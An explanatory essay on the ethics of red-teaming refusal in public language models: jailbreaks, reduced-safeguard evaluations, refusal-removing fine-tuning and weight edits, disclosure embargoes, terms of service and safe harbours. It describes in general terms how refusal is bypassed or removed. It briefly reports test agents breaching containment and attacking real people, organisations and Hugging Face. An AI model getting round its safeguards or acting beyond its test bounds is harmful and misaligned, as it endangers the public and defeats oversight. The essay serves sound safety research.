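# Ethical and professional norms for red-teaming refusal in publicly deployed language models

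## What refusal testing is and what decisions it requires

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse certain requests. A model should decline, for example, to help a user make a nerve agent or break into a hospital's network. Refusal testing examines how well that training holds. Testers switch refusal off, remove it from a copy of the model, or look for inputs that get around it, and then record what the model does. Refusal testing is a branch of red-teaming, a term AI researchers borrowed from computer security for searching systematically for weaknesses by acting as an attacker would.

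Unlike most software tests, a successful refusal test produces some of what refusal is meant to prevent. It yields harmful text at the least, and often a reusable way to get more. Testers therefore need rules of conduct as well as methods, and the right rules depend on the kind of model and on what the test produces.

### Refusal and the safeguards around it

In the narrow sense, a model refuses when it declines a request that its developer trained it to treat as harmful. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines refusal more broadly, as any uninformative reply to a query, whether it comes from the model's own parameters (the numbers, or weights, learned in training that determine how it turns input into output) or from a separate classifier that watches for harmful topics. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and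 Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a closed system blocks a request, a researcher often cannot tell whether a filter caught the input, the model declined or the user interface cut the answer off. It helps to keep "refusal" for the model's own behaviour and to use "safeguards" for everything that prevents misuse of a deployed model: refusal training, classifiers, access controls and monitoring.

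The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by function. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep such people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep both effective over time. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report released with the model) lists the safeguards the company relies on for chemical and biological risks. They are real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, a bug bounty that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, threat intelligence, rapid response to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. Developers layer safeguards so that one can fail without the whole system failing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses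 data up to August 2025, notes progress in this layering but also that attackers still succeeded at a high rate.

What a model ought to refuse is a policy choice. This is clearest in cybersecurity, where the explanation that helps a defender fix a vulnerability also helps an intruder exploit it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that rules by topic are too crude for this field and proposes judging each request on several dimensions instead. So an answer to a question about hacking is not in itself a failure of refusal. The tester has to know which requests the developer chose to block, and these may include some that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block such requests as a deliberate safety margin. A jailbreak that gets answers only to requests in that margin gives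 an attacker little help.

A model that refuses every dangerous request may be unable to help or merely unwilling, and a test of the deployed product cannot separate the two. Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to measure dangerous abilities on a version that refuses nothing, and to measure separately how well the released version refuses. They set out what follows from each combination:

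- No dangerous ability, firm refusal: release looks safe, whether on a hosted service or with open weights.
- No dangerous ability, weak refusal: release may still be safe, but the developer should strengthen refusal before a more capable model arrives.
- Dangerous ability, firm refusal: a hosted service with restrictions may be safe, and publishing the weights is not.
- Dangerous ability, weak refusal: no release in any form until the safeguards improve.

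The scheme depends on the accuracy of its two measurements, and both tend to make a model look safer than it is. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and they cannot find every jailbreak, so "no dangerous ability" means that nobody found one. Even so, the two-part idea has entered written rules. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), requires signatories to give evaluation teams access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations and to test the mitigations under adversarial pressure. According to the European Commission, this chapter of the code applies only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models.

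### Hosted models and open-weight models

Users reach a hosted model only through its developer's service, so the developer can change its safeguards at any time. Anyone can download, alter and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes increasing levels of hosted access, from offering only an app, to letting customers' own programs send requests, to letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they supply).

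How much a flaw report helps a defender depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that many safeguards sit outside the model and that an operator can adjust them without the expense of retraining. On a hosted service, such a change reaches every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Sites that host downloads can remove a harmful copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that this deters many casual users, while motivated ones look for a copy elsewhere.

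For research, however, open weights have the advantage. Longpre and colleagues write that rigorous testing often requires access to the model's internal workings, both the base and safety-trained versions, and a model that stays the same from month to month. Hosted services rarely provide all of this. Open weights at least stay fixed and can be inspected, which is why so much research on refusal uses them. Attacks that researchers develop on open weights sometimes work on closed models as well.

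In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If the gap stays about that size, somebody planning an open release next year may have to consider a dangerous ability that a developer finds in a hosted model today.

### Four kinds of test

Testers can study refusal with an ordinary account or with full control of the parameters, and the access shapes everything else about the test.

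| Test | Who can run it | What it measures | What it leaves behind | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a hosted model from outside | Anyone with an account | Whether the deployed safeguards hold | A technique and the harmful outputs it produced | Usually possible, for all users at once |
| A developer's reduced-safeguard evaluation | The developer and testers it admits | What the model can do when little holds it back | Records of dangerous outputs; a low-refusal version that needs guarding | No patch to make: the result informs the release decision |
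| Fine-tuning that weakens refusal | Customers of a fine-tuning service; anyone with open weights | How well refusal survives further training | Training examples and an altered model | Possible on a hosted service; impossible for open weights already released |
| Altering an open-weight model's parameters | Anyone with the weights and some skill | What a determined user could get from the release | A refusal-removed model | None for released copies; only a later model can differ |

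A jailbreak is an input technique that makes a deployed model give help its safeguards should block. The range of requests a jailbreak works on matters more than the fact that it exists. Anthropic separates narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. After a report of a bypass in Claude Fable 5, a model that the company suspended for all users in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that by its own count blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Fixes also cover only the jailbreaks testers have found so far, and attackers go on to look for others.

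In a reduced-safeguard evaluation, testers weaken or turn off refusals or classifiers to find out what the model can do. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran automated biological tests on several snapshots of the model and on a "helpful-only" version without harmlessness safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability. Governments also run these evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that developers let the institute, as a trusted partner, switch off their cyber classifiers, and that the institute gave the models internet access to match what a capable human attacker would have.

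This test has hazards, although it looks like the tidiest because no outsider needs to learn a new technique. Bowen and colleagues warn that a model version without mitigations is a prime target for theft. Containment, the technical limits that keep a tested model from reaching systems outside the test, can also fail. In July 2026, agents under test at AISI acted against real people and organisations, and the institute later worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. OpenAI has also reported that agents in one of its evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

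Fine-tuning has ordinary uses, such as adapting a model to legal drafting. Testers use it to check whether a model still refuses after someone trains it further, since that training can remove refusals deliberately or by accident. Refusal often does not survive. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews work in which researchers cheaply undid safety training in models with public weights, and also weakened it through a hosted model's fine-tuning service. On a hosted service, the developer keeps the altered model and can delete it, screen what customers upload or close the service. The developer has no control over a copy that someone fine-tunes at home.

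That is the reason to run the test before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities for open-weight models. OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models in such a test and reported that they did not reach its high capability thresholds. The result is evidence that the models could do limited damage even without refusal. It is little evidence about whether refusal survived, but for an open release the limit on damage is more useful to know.

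Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them directly. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in many chat models to a simple internal feature, which made refusal easy to remove. Since then, showing that one more open-weight model can lose its refusals adds little by itself. It is still worth measuring how capable the altered model is, and whether a different way of building models would resist the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one candidate, removing harmful material from the training data, which a developer must do before training the model. By its account, this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities.

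### Who tests, and what they have to decide

Developers' own staff have the deepest access and can change the product to fix faults they find. Contracted testers bring skills that the developer lacks. For example, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped to develop virology tasks for Anthropic's evaluations, and Dyno Therapeutics graded others. Government institutes such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test by agreement with developers and answer to the state. Academics and independent researchers mostly work with ordinary accounts or open weights. Of these groups, they are the freest to reach their own conclusions, but their access depends most on the company's tolerance. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of leading companies prohibited independent testing of most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended some researchers' accounts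 without warning.

Anyone who tests refusals has to decide what to test and how far to take it. A tester can sometimes establish that a safeguard fails without getting a complete and accurate harmful answer, but may need something close to one to judge how dangerous the model is. The idea of uplift connects these two questions. Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what other available tools already give. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, gave internet search as an example of such a tool. If a search or a weaker public model would explain something as well as a jailbroken model does, the jailbroken model provides almost no uplift, however alarming its answer looks. Marginal risk applies the same comparison to a whole release, and is the risk that the release adds to what is already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a series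 of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a substantial one.

How far testers are willing to go also depends on whether they are protected. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Under one, a doctoral student who follows the published rules can send a chatbot several hundred harmful requests for a study without losing her account or hearing from the company's lawyers. Longpre and colleagues think that without such a promise, researchers have reason to choose milder problems over the ones that matter most.

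Researchers must then decide whom to tell about a flaw, and when. The precedent from cybersecurity is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, allows an agreed, limited time for a fix (the embargo), and then publishes. For instance, a researcher might send a jailbreak to the developer in March, wait while the company trains a new classifier, and describe the flaw publicly in June. Barton-Cooper and Gleave trace the practice to CERT/CC, a US centre that has taken reports of software flaws since 1988 and coordinates fixes among the affected companies. Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can fix the flaw. An embargo achieves much less for an open-weight model already in circulation, though it may allow time to warn the businesses that build on the model or to change the next version.

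Last, testers decide which artefacts to release. An artefact is anything a study produces that others could reuse, such as outputs, prompts, code or altered weights. Testers can release some artefacts and withhold others. For example, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) comes with enough public code, data and labels for a reader to reproduce every table and figure, but its authors share the models' actual answers only on request.

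Few testers have settled rules for these decisions. Longpre and colleagues, drawing on informal conversations among people in the field in 2024, reported that researchers disagreed about which forms of red-teaming were acceptable, whether to notify a company before publishing, and whether to release findings, methods or prompts at all. Many copied what earlier researchers had done. Some showed their most sensitive results only to close personal contacts, which kept the results from the public and from most of the people who could have checked them.

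## Ethical arguments for testing, publishing and withholding

Much of the ethics of refusal testing comes from medical research and security research. Medical researchers have long had rules for experiments that may hurt people, and security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about what to do after finding a flaw. The security arguments work best when somebody can repair the flaw, but flaws in refusal often can't be repaired.

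### Four principles for research that can do harm

Two leading security conferences, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and USENIX Security, have pointed their authors to *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012). A working group wrote the report with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to the ethics of medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth. To see what these principles require, suppose a university team wants to know whether a hosted chatbot reliably refuses to explain how to make a toxin. The team plans to send several hundred requests and pay people to grade the answers.

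Respect for persons means letting people judge their own interests. Researchers explain the study and its risks, and participants decide whether to take part and may leave at any time. In the toxin study this applies to the graders, who should know before they sign up that they may have to read disturbing or dangerous material. The principle also covers people who are not subjects of a study but are affected by it. If the team added requests to harass somebody, using a real person's name could involve that person in the test, and an invented name would test refusal just as well.

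Beneficence requires the team to work out the likely harms and benefits for everyone with a stake, then design the study so that the benefits are large and the harms small. It allows some risk. *The Menlo Report* gives the example of a researcher who runs live malicious software to study it. The software may escape several layers of protection and infect other machines, and the researcher has to weigh that risk against what the study could teach. Only benefits to society count, so the team cannot count its own publication as a benefit. The report lists malicious actors as stakeholders because they also read published results. For the toxin study, beneficence means stopping once refusal has clearly failed, storing the answers securely, deleting them once they are no longer needed to check the results, and deciding in advance whom to call if something leaks.

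Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. Researchers should not choose a group to study merely because it is convenient. A team that tests only in English learns little about how well refusal holds for users of other languages. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, warn that security research on language technology may overlook languages with little digital text. Justice also applies to disclosure. When a flaw becomes public, developers bear the burden, and malicious actors may get most of the short-term benefit because they can exploit the flaw faster than anyone can repair it.

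The working group added the principle of respect for law and public interest. Under this principle, researchers should find out which laws and contracts apply, including the terms of use for a hosted service. If a law contravenes the public interest, they need a defensible reason for what they do and must accept the consequences. They should also be open about their methods and results so that others can hold them to account.

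Openness and beneficence conflict in the toxin study. Readers could check the study most easily if the team published every request and answer, but then anyone who wanted a toxin could use them too. The Menlo Report recommends making data available for legitimate research under controls that depend on the risk. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) points out the same conflict in the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for AI. One of the Declaration's principles favours restricting dangerous work, while another calls for AI research to stay open to all. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) argue in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* that lists of principles therefore need rules of priority.

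### When consequences and duties disagree

Kohno and colleagues trace many disagreements about research ethics to two ways of reasoning. Consequentialists choose the action with the best overall outcome. Deontologists start from the duties people owe one another, so they can judge an act wrong even if it would do more good in total. In the trolley problem, the standard illustration, diverting a runaway trolley saves five people and kills one. A consequentialist will usually divert it, but someone who holds an absolute duty not to kill will not.

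In one security thought experiment, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant that nobody can patch because the manufacturer has gone out of business. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life. By stipulation, no attacker will ever exploit the flaw, even if everybody knows about it, and security specialists would learn nothing new from it. The researchers can tell everybody or nobody. A consequentialist would tell nobody, because the news would frighten patients, and some would refuse the implant or have it removed and die sooner. On the duty-based view, the researchers must tell everybody, because patients have a right to make an informed choice about their own bodies, even if most of them would rather not know.

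A similar case could arise with an open-weight model. A small company released the model and then closed, schools still run a homework assistant on it, and a researcher discovers that its refusals are easy to get around. This case is less of a dilemma for two reasons. First, publishing the method would lead to real misuse, and Kohno and colleagues accept that duty-based reasoning must then count the rights of the people whom publication exposes. Second, the researcher can warn the schools that the refusals are unreliable without explaining how to defeat them, an option that the implant case rules out. Both ways of reasoning permit this warning, and arguably both require it.

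The two approaches also agree that in an ordinary case, where the manufacturer still exists and can repair the flaw, the researchers should tell it before the public. Kohno and colleagues then consider harder variants. In one, the company ignores security and would go to court to block publication, so a private report would leave users worse off than any other choice. In another, nobody knows how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves. In a third, a doctoral student cannot graduate if a lawsuit stops the paper.

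The student's position is an extreme form of a common one. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, describe the pressure on researchers to publish quickly for the sake of tenure and grants. That pressure tempts researchers to decide first and then pick a moral theory that supports the decision. Kohno and colleagues warn against this. They suggest that researchers state their own interest in the result, list everyone the decision could affect, and write down the benefits, harms and rights at stake for each person under each option, both if an attacker appears and if none does.

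### Full disclosure, secrecy and coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have mainly disagreed about whom to tell about a flaw, and when. InfoWorld's *The full disclosure debate* defines full disclosure as publishing every detail as soon as possible, even if the vendor doesn't know and no defence exists. According to Happe and Cito's *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (2025), the practice arose in the early 2000s because software companies were delaying disclosure or threatening to sue the people who found flaws.

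Schneier (2007) argues in *Debating Full Disclosure* that secrecy does not protect users, because attackers can find flaws for themselves, and does not lead to repairs, because companies do not spend money on flaws that the public never hears about. Publication can also help defenders get attention inside their own organisations. In *Anti hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, the security writers behind *Hacking Exposed* report that system administrators had used published details to persuade their managers to take security seriously.

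The argument for secrecy starts from what attackers did with published details of security flaws. Computer worms such as Code Red and Nimda caused billions of dollars of damage in 2001. That October, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, wrote in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that the worms' creators had needed help and the security community had given it to them. He wanted researchers to stop publishing "blueprints" for such weapons. Later evidence supports his concern about speed. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers exploited more than half of the widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. This suggests that defenders have very little time when attacks come, but the figure leaves out flaws that were not widely exploited, so it doesn't measure how often disclosure leads to attacks.

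Coordinated disclosure is meant to address both complaints. The vendor can prepare a fix before attackers learn the details, and it has a reason to hurry because publication will follow. *"Faux" Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2006), a reply to an earlier post by Schneier, argues that vendors fix flaws because of the threat of full disclosure. If that is right, a researcher loses little by waiting while a vendor works on a fix.

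The threat to publish needs a deadline, however, since a vendor can otherwise use the disclosure process to delay publication indefinitely. Happe and Cito describe the deadlines that researchers adopted in response. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix and then waits another 30 days before publishing. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports researchers' findings to vendors, allows 120 days. Lent and colleagues note that if no vendor exists to make a repair, a finder can go to a computer emergency response team or another trusted group, which can act on the information without making it public.

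For a flaw that a vendor can fix, coordinated disclosure with a firm deadline seems clearly better than either alternative. The deadline keeps pressure on the vendor, as Schneier wanted, and the details stay private during the weeks when Culp's worry is most serious.

### Publishing working attack tools

Security specialists commonly release attack tools as open source, even though handing out a program that exploits a flaw is different from describing the flaw. These tools usually automate a general technique, such as trying many possible addresses on a website. Happe and Cito distinguish them from exploits for one specific flaw, which often go through a disclosure process before release. Happe and Cito endorse the argument that restricting tools does more harm than good, because criminals can buy equivalents on black markets while law-abiding defenders cannot.

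Researchers who build attack programs around language models disagree about how much to publish. Fang and colleagues, whose programs broke into websites, withheld the detailed steps because they expected the harm of release to outweigh the benefit. Zhang and colleagues released the code for CyBench, a set of tests of hacking skill, arguing that science depends on reproducible results. Happe and Cito lean towards release. They accept that more autonomous tools could do more damage, but they would respond with safeguards such as human approval of risky steps. These safeguards are the weakest part of their case, since anyone who has the code can delete the approval step.

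Happe and Cito also look out for convenient reasoning about harm, and want a paper's ethics section to be consistent with its results. In one paper they reviewed, Singer and colleagues report that their system carried out complete multistage attacks in five of ten test environments, but in the ethics section they play down the possible harm on the grounds that the system has few attack capabilities.

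Their distinction is fairly clear at the extremes when applied to refusal. A program that measures refusal across many models resembles a general testing tool, and its makers have a good case for releasing it. A universal jailbreak for a service still in use is more like an exploit for an unpatched flaw, so whoever finds it should tell the developer first. A model with its refusal removed fits neither category, because anyone who can run a model can use it and there may be no fix to wait for.

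### How far the comparison with software holds

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe what determines whether publication helps defenders more than attackers, which varies by field. Publication adds little to attackers' abilities if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway, and nothing if they cannot use it. It most helps attackers in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a result but could not have found it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew, how many more people will now work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

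Software flaws do well on these tests because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main examples are machine-written text and cloned voices. Criminals who imitate a chief executive's voice exploit people's habit of trusting familiar voices, which no company can patch. A jailbreak is more like a software flaw because it exploits a product that a company controls. Their conclusion therefore does not automatically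 apply to refusal research, although the questions they raise do.

The comparison with software holds only partly for a hosted model, because a fix such as Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 covers only the jailbreaks found so far. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a superficial change can remove a weakness or whether the weakness is fundamental to the system. With jailbreaks, a superficial change may well block the reported example without fixing the underlying weakness.

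Like locks already installed, released model weights are hard for their maker to fix once a flaw is known. Users may also not want the fix. People who run vulnerable software usually want a patch because they are the ones at risk, but someone running a language model may want the harmful answer and so have no reason to give up the old copy. Publishing the flaw can still help an honest business choose a safer model.

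Some jailbreaks work on models from several developers, so the researcher has several companies to notify, and they will not all finish their fixes at the same time. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, points out that for many harmful uses of AI it is unclear whom to notify, and that it may be hard to find the right people without announcing the danger.

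What a researcher publishes matters as much as whether she publishes. In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, a scientific insight mostly helps highly capable attackers, code helps less capable ones, and trained weights help people who could not afford to train a model. On this reasoning, a paper that explains why refusal fails is the safest thing to release, and a model with refusal removed is the most dangerous. They also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasoned this way, everything would be published. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make. By that standard, low marginal risk is a weak justification for publishing if the risk is low only because colleagues have already published similar work.

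There are also good arguments for publishing. Lent and colleagues observe that most security researchers who study language models have few resources, and that they can help one another keep up with attackers by sharing code. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the benefits of openness that are unrelated to security, such as faster science and better outside scrutiny of laboratories. A study showing that a company's safeguards work less well than it claims has this kind of value even if defenders learn nothing from it. But in many cases the researchers could publish the failure rate, and let a few independent experts check it, without releasing the method.

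### What waiting costs: a worked example

The right length for an embargo depends on how soon somebody else is likely to find the flaw. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that each week there is a 5% chance that another person finds it, whatever happened in the weeks before. The chance that nobody does so in one week is 0.95, and over *n* weeks it is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that somebody does is therefore:

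1 − 0.95ⁿ

For a four-week embargo this comes to about 18.5%. For a year of silence it is about 93%.

These figures depend heavily on the weekly chance of discovery. At 1%, they fall to about 4% for four weeks and 41% for a year. At 20%, the chance is already 59% after four weeks, and a shorter embargo may be wise even if the fix is rough. Who the other finders might be also matters. If one finder in five would misuse the flaw, a 5% weekly chance of discovery means a 1% weekly chance that someone who would misuse it finds it. Researchers seldom know any of these rates, and Kohno and colleagues add that researchers may not know whether attackers already have the flaw. If attackers do have it, waiting no longer keeps it from them, which is the reasoning behind Project Zero's seven-day rule.

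These percentages don't show how long other people know about the flaw. The following table gives the average time over one year at the 5% rate, counting from the end of the week of discovery. "Private" weeks are weeks when at least one other person knows about the flaw but the public does not. If the researcher tells nobody, the flaw is not fixed, because the table assumes that other finders do not report it either.

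| What the researcher does | If a complete fix takes four weeks | If no fix is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the method at once | 4 public weeks | 52 public weeks |
| Tells the developer, waits four weeks, then publishes | 0.3 private weeks | 0.3 private weeks, then 48 public weeks |
| Tells nobody for a year | 33 private weeks | 33 private weeks |

With a complete fix on the way, the embargo is far better than either publishing at once or telling nobody. Those two alternatives are closer to each other. Telling nobody leads to about eight times as many weeks of exposure, so it does less harm than publishing at once only if a week of exposure is more than eight times as bad when the flaw is public. Schneier and Culp could both accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how much worse public exposure is.

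Publishing the details of a jailbreak can still add risk after a partial fix. Suppose the developer blocks the reported jailbreak after four weeks, but each week afterwards there is a 1% chance that somebody finds a variant that still works. The chance that somebody has found one by the end of the year is about 38%. If the published details raise the weekly chance to 3%, the chance by the end of the year rises to about 77%. The researcher then has a reason to describe the flaw only in general terms, even after the fix.

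Timing publication is harder when a flaw affects several developers. If one needs four weeks to fix it and another needs thirteen, an embargo that protects both must last thirteen weeks, and the chance that somebody else finds the flaw in that time is about 49%. Publishing after four weeks would leave the slower developer's service exposed to every reader for nine weeks.

When no fix is possible, as with an open-weight model already in circulation, publishing the method no longer shortens the exposure. It replaces 33 weeks of private exposure with as many as 52 weeks of public exposure, and an embargo only postpones this. Silence doesn't protect users for long either, since after two years the chance that somebody else has found the flaw exceeds 99%. At the 5% rate, discovery takes 20 weeks on average, so the researcher has roughly that long to warn businesses and improve the next model.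 Partnership on AI suggests several ways to time a later release, such as setting a date to reconsider or waiting until another group is close to publishing similar work. The researcher can warn businesses before then, because they can act on the news that refusal fails without knowing the method.

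## Permission to test: terms of service, safe harbours and law

A researcher who reports a flaw privately and waits for the fix may still have broken a contract by finding it. Anyone who opens an account to use a hosted model accepts the developer's terms of service, which normally include a usage policy listing prohibited uses. If the policy covers the requests in a refusal test, the developer may close the account or sue. The developer can exempt researchers from its own rules, but not from criminal law.

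### Usage policies and licences

OpenAI's terms of use forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations we put on our Services". On a plain reading, every jailbreak breaks that rule, whatever the tester's purpose. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from October 29, 2025, warn that anyone who circumvents the company's safeguards may lose access "or experience other penalties". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are effective from November 20, 2026. Because the policies can change during a study that runs for several months, testers should keep a copy of each version that applied to their work.

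Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced changes on cybersecurity and AI agents, in force from September 15, 2025. Anthropic's usage policy bans using Claude to bypass security controls "without authorization". Subject to a further condition, it exempts security research on systems that the user owns or operates, research that the system's owner has authorised, and research within an authorised bug bounty or disclosure policy. The exemption is for those who use Claude to test other systems, such as a bank probing its own network. Even if it were read to include tests of Claude itself, a student probing Claude's refusals would need Anthropic's authorisation, because she neither owns nor operates Claude.

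Anthropic's separate policy for people who report vulnerabilities limits testers to what is "minimally required to reasonably prove that such potential vulnerability exists", as quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (January 2026). This limit suits someone who has found one hole in a login page, but it is poorly suited to a refusal study. A tester can prove with one request that refusal sometimes fails, but needs hundreds to measure how often.

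Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, had a more permissive policy in 2024. Longpre and colleagues quote it: "Intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks are allowable". (An API is the interface that customers' programs send requests to.) Testers had to report outputs that broke the rules immediately and use them only to document the attack responsibly.

Suppose a doctoral student wants to send 300 harmful requests to a model, some with a jailbreak, without asking anyone first. Her position depends on which model she picks. The rows on hosted models are based on Longpre and colleagues' review of seven companies in early 2024.

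| Model and date | Do the rules allow the test? | What she risks |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's hosted model, early 2024 | Yes, on the reporting conditions above | A dispute over those conditions, since Cohere made no explicit legal promise |
| OpenAI's hosted models, early 2024 | The general terms forbade it, but a new safe harbour covered some academic safety research | Suspension, although enforcement was often lax |
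| Midjourney's image generator, early 2024 | No | Repeated bans and the loss of subscription fees |
| Llama 3.2 open weights, September 2024 | No: Meta's policy for the model forbids circumventing or removing safety measures | The licence, and possibly a lawsuit |
| gpt-oss open weights, August 2025 | Yes: OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify the model freely | Little from the developer, if she obeys the law |

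A company that tolerates a test without formally permitting it can forbid it without notice. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending researchers during public-interest research, and Midjourney did so most often. Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist who showed that its system reproduced copyrighted images, and it did not refund his fees. Of the seven companies in the review, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had any appeals process. If a research group uses the same account for all its other work, a suspension could disrupt that work too, which would be a much greater loss than the subscription fee.

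The developer of an open-weight model has no user accounts to suspend, so it can only terminate the licence or enforce it in court. A ban on removing refusal therefore mostly affects organisations that are careful about contracts, such as universities, companies and sites that host downloads. It may stop a university from publishing or even making an altered model, while an anonymous user ignores it.

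### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a safe harbour made up of two promises. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue, or threaten to sue, over good-faith research that follows its vulnerability disclosure policy (its published rules for testing and reporting). The company would treat the research as authorised under US computer-misuse law, bring no copyright claim for bypassing safeguards, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

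A researcher with that promise could still lose her account, so the proposal adds a technical safe harbour. The company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts for good-faith research. It also runs an access programme with independent and timely review, hears appeals, and reinstates researchers it has wrongly suspended. It may not restrict research merely because the results could be against its interests.

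The proposal offers two ways to tell researchers from other users. Universities, government bodies or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, and each would be responsible for any misuse by the people it approved. The University of Michigan played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, researchers could register plans listing names, subjects and dates, which the company would consult if its systems flagged a researcher's account. A plan to test refusals about chemical weapons in March would explain a burst of such requests that month, but not requests for malware in June.

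Researchers accept duties in return. They test only the systems that the company has opened to testing, report flaws promptly, and observe an embargo, usually of 90 days. They don't disrupt services or harm users. If they come across other people's private data, they stop, report it and delete their copies. These duties come from software security and don't address the main hazard of refusal testing, which is the harmful text it produces. None of them limits how much of this text a tester may collect or how long she may keep it. Cohere partly fills this gap by allowing testers to use such text only to document the attack.

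In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith under their existing safe harbours for security research. Longpre and colleagues regard removing that discretion as the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. A company is poorly placed to judge the motives of a researcher whose report has just embarrassed it.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter accompanying the paper, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the paper's authors. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, the letter's organisers said it was mainly about proprietary models with millions of users. The signatures are good evidence that researchers were worried, but they don't show how many studies people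 abandoned, or whether they did so for fear of lawsuits or of losing their accounts, a distinction that later mattered to the US Copyright Office.

Protection for researchers might also shelter people who only pretend to do research. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. Anyone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules loses the protection, so misuse stays as punishable as before. This seems right for the legal promise, because the threat of a contract claim was unlikely to stop a criminal anyway.

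The reply is weaker for the promise not to suspend accounts, because a review after the event comes too late if the account holder already has the instructions he wanted. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from malicious users is the hard part, and call for more empirical study of the trade-off. Requiring testers to register through a recognised institution would lower the risk but exclude independent testers, whom the proposal was partly meant to help. A developer could reasonably give everybody the legal promise but, for the most dangerous subjects, protect only vetted testers from suspension.

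### What developers and platforms have adopted

OpenAI was the first to act, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. In February 2025 Stanford HAI reported that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection, but that conclusion rests on the 2024 review of seven companies. The same month, IBM (2025) published a safe harbour for people who test in good faith for "a security flaw or vulnerability". A tester who gets a model to write extremist propaganda could not be sure that this wording covers her.

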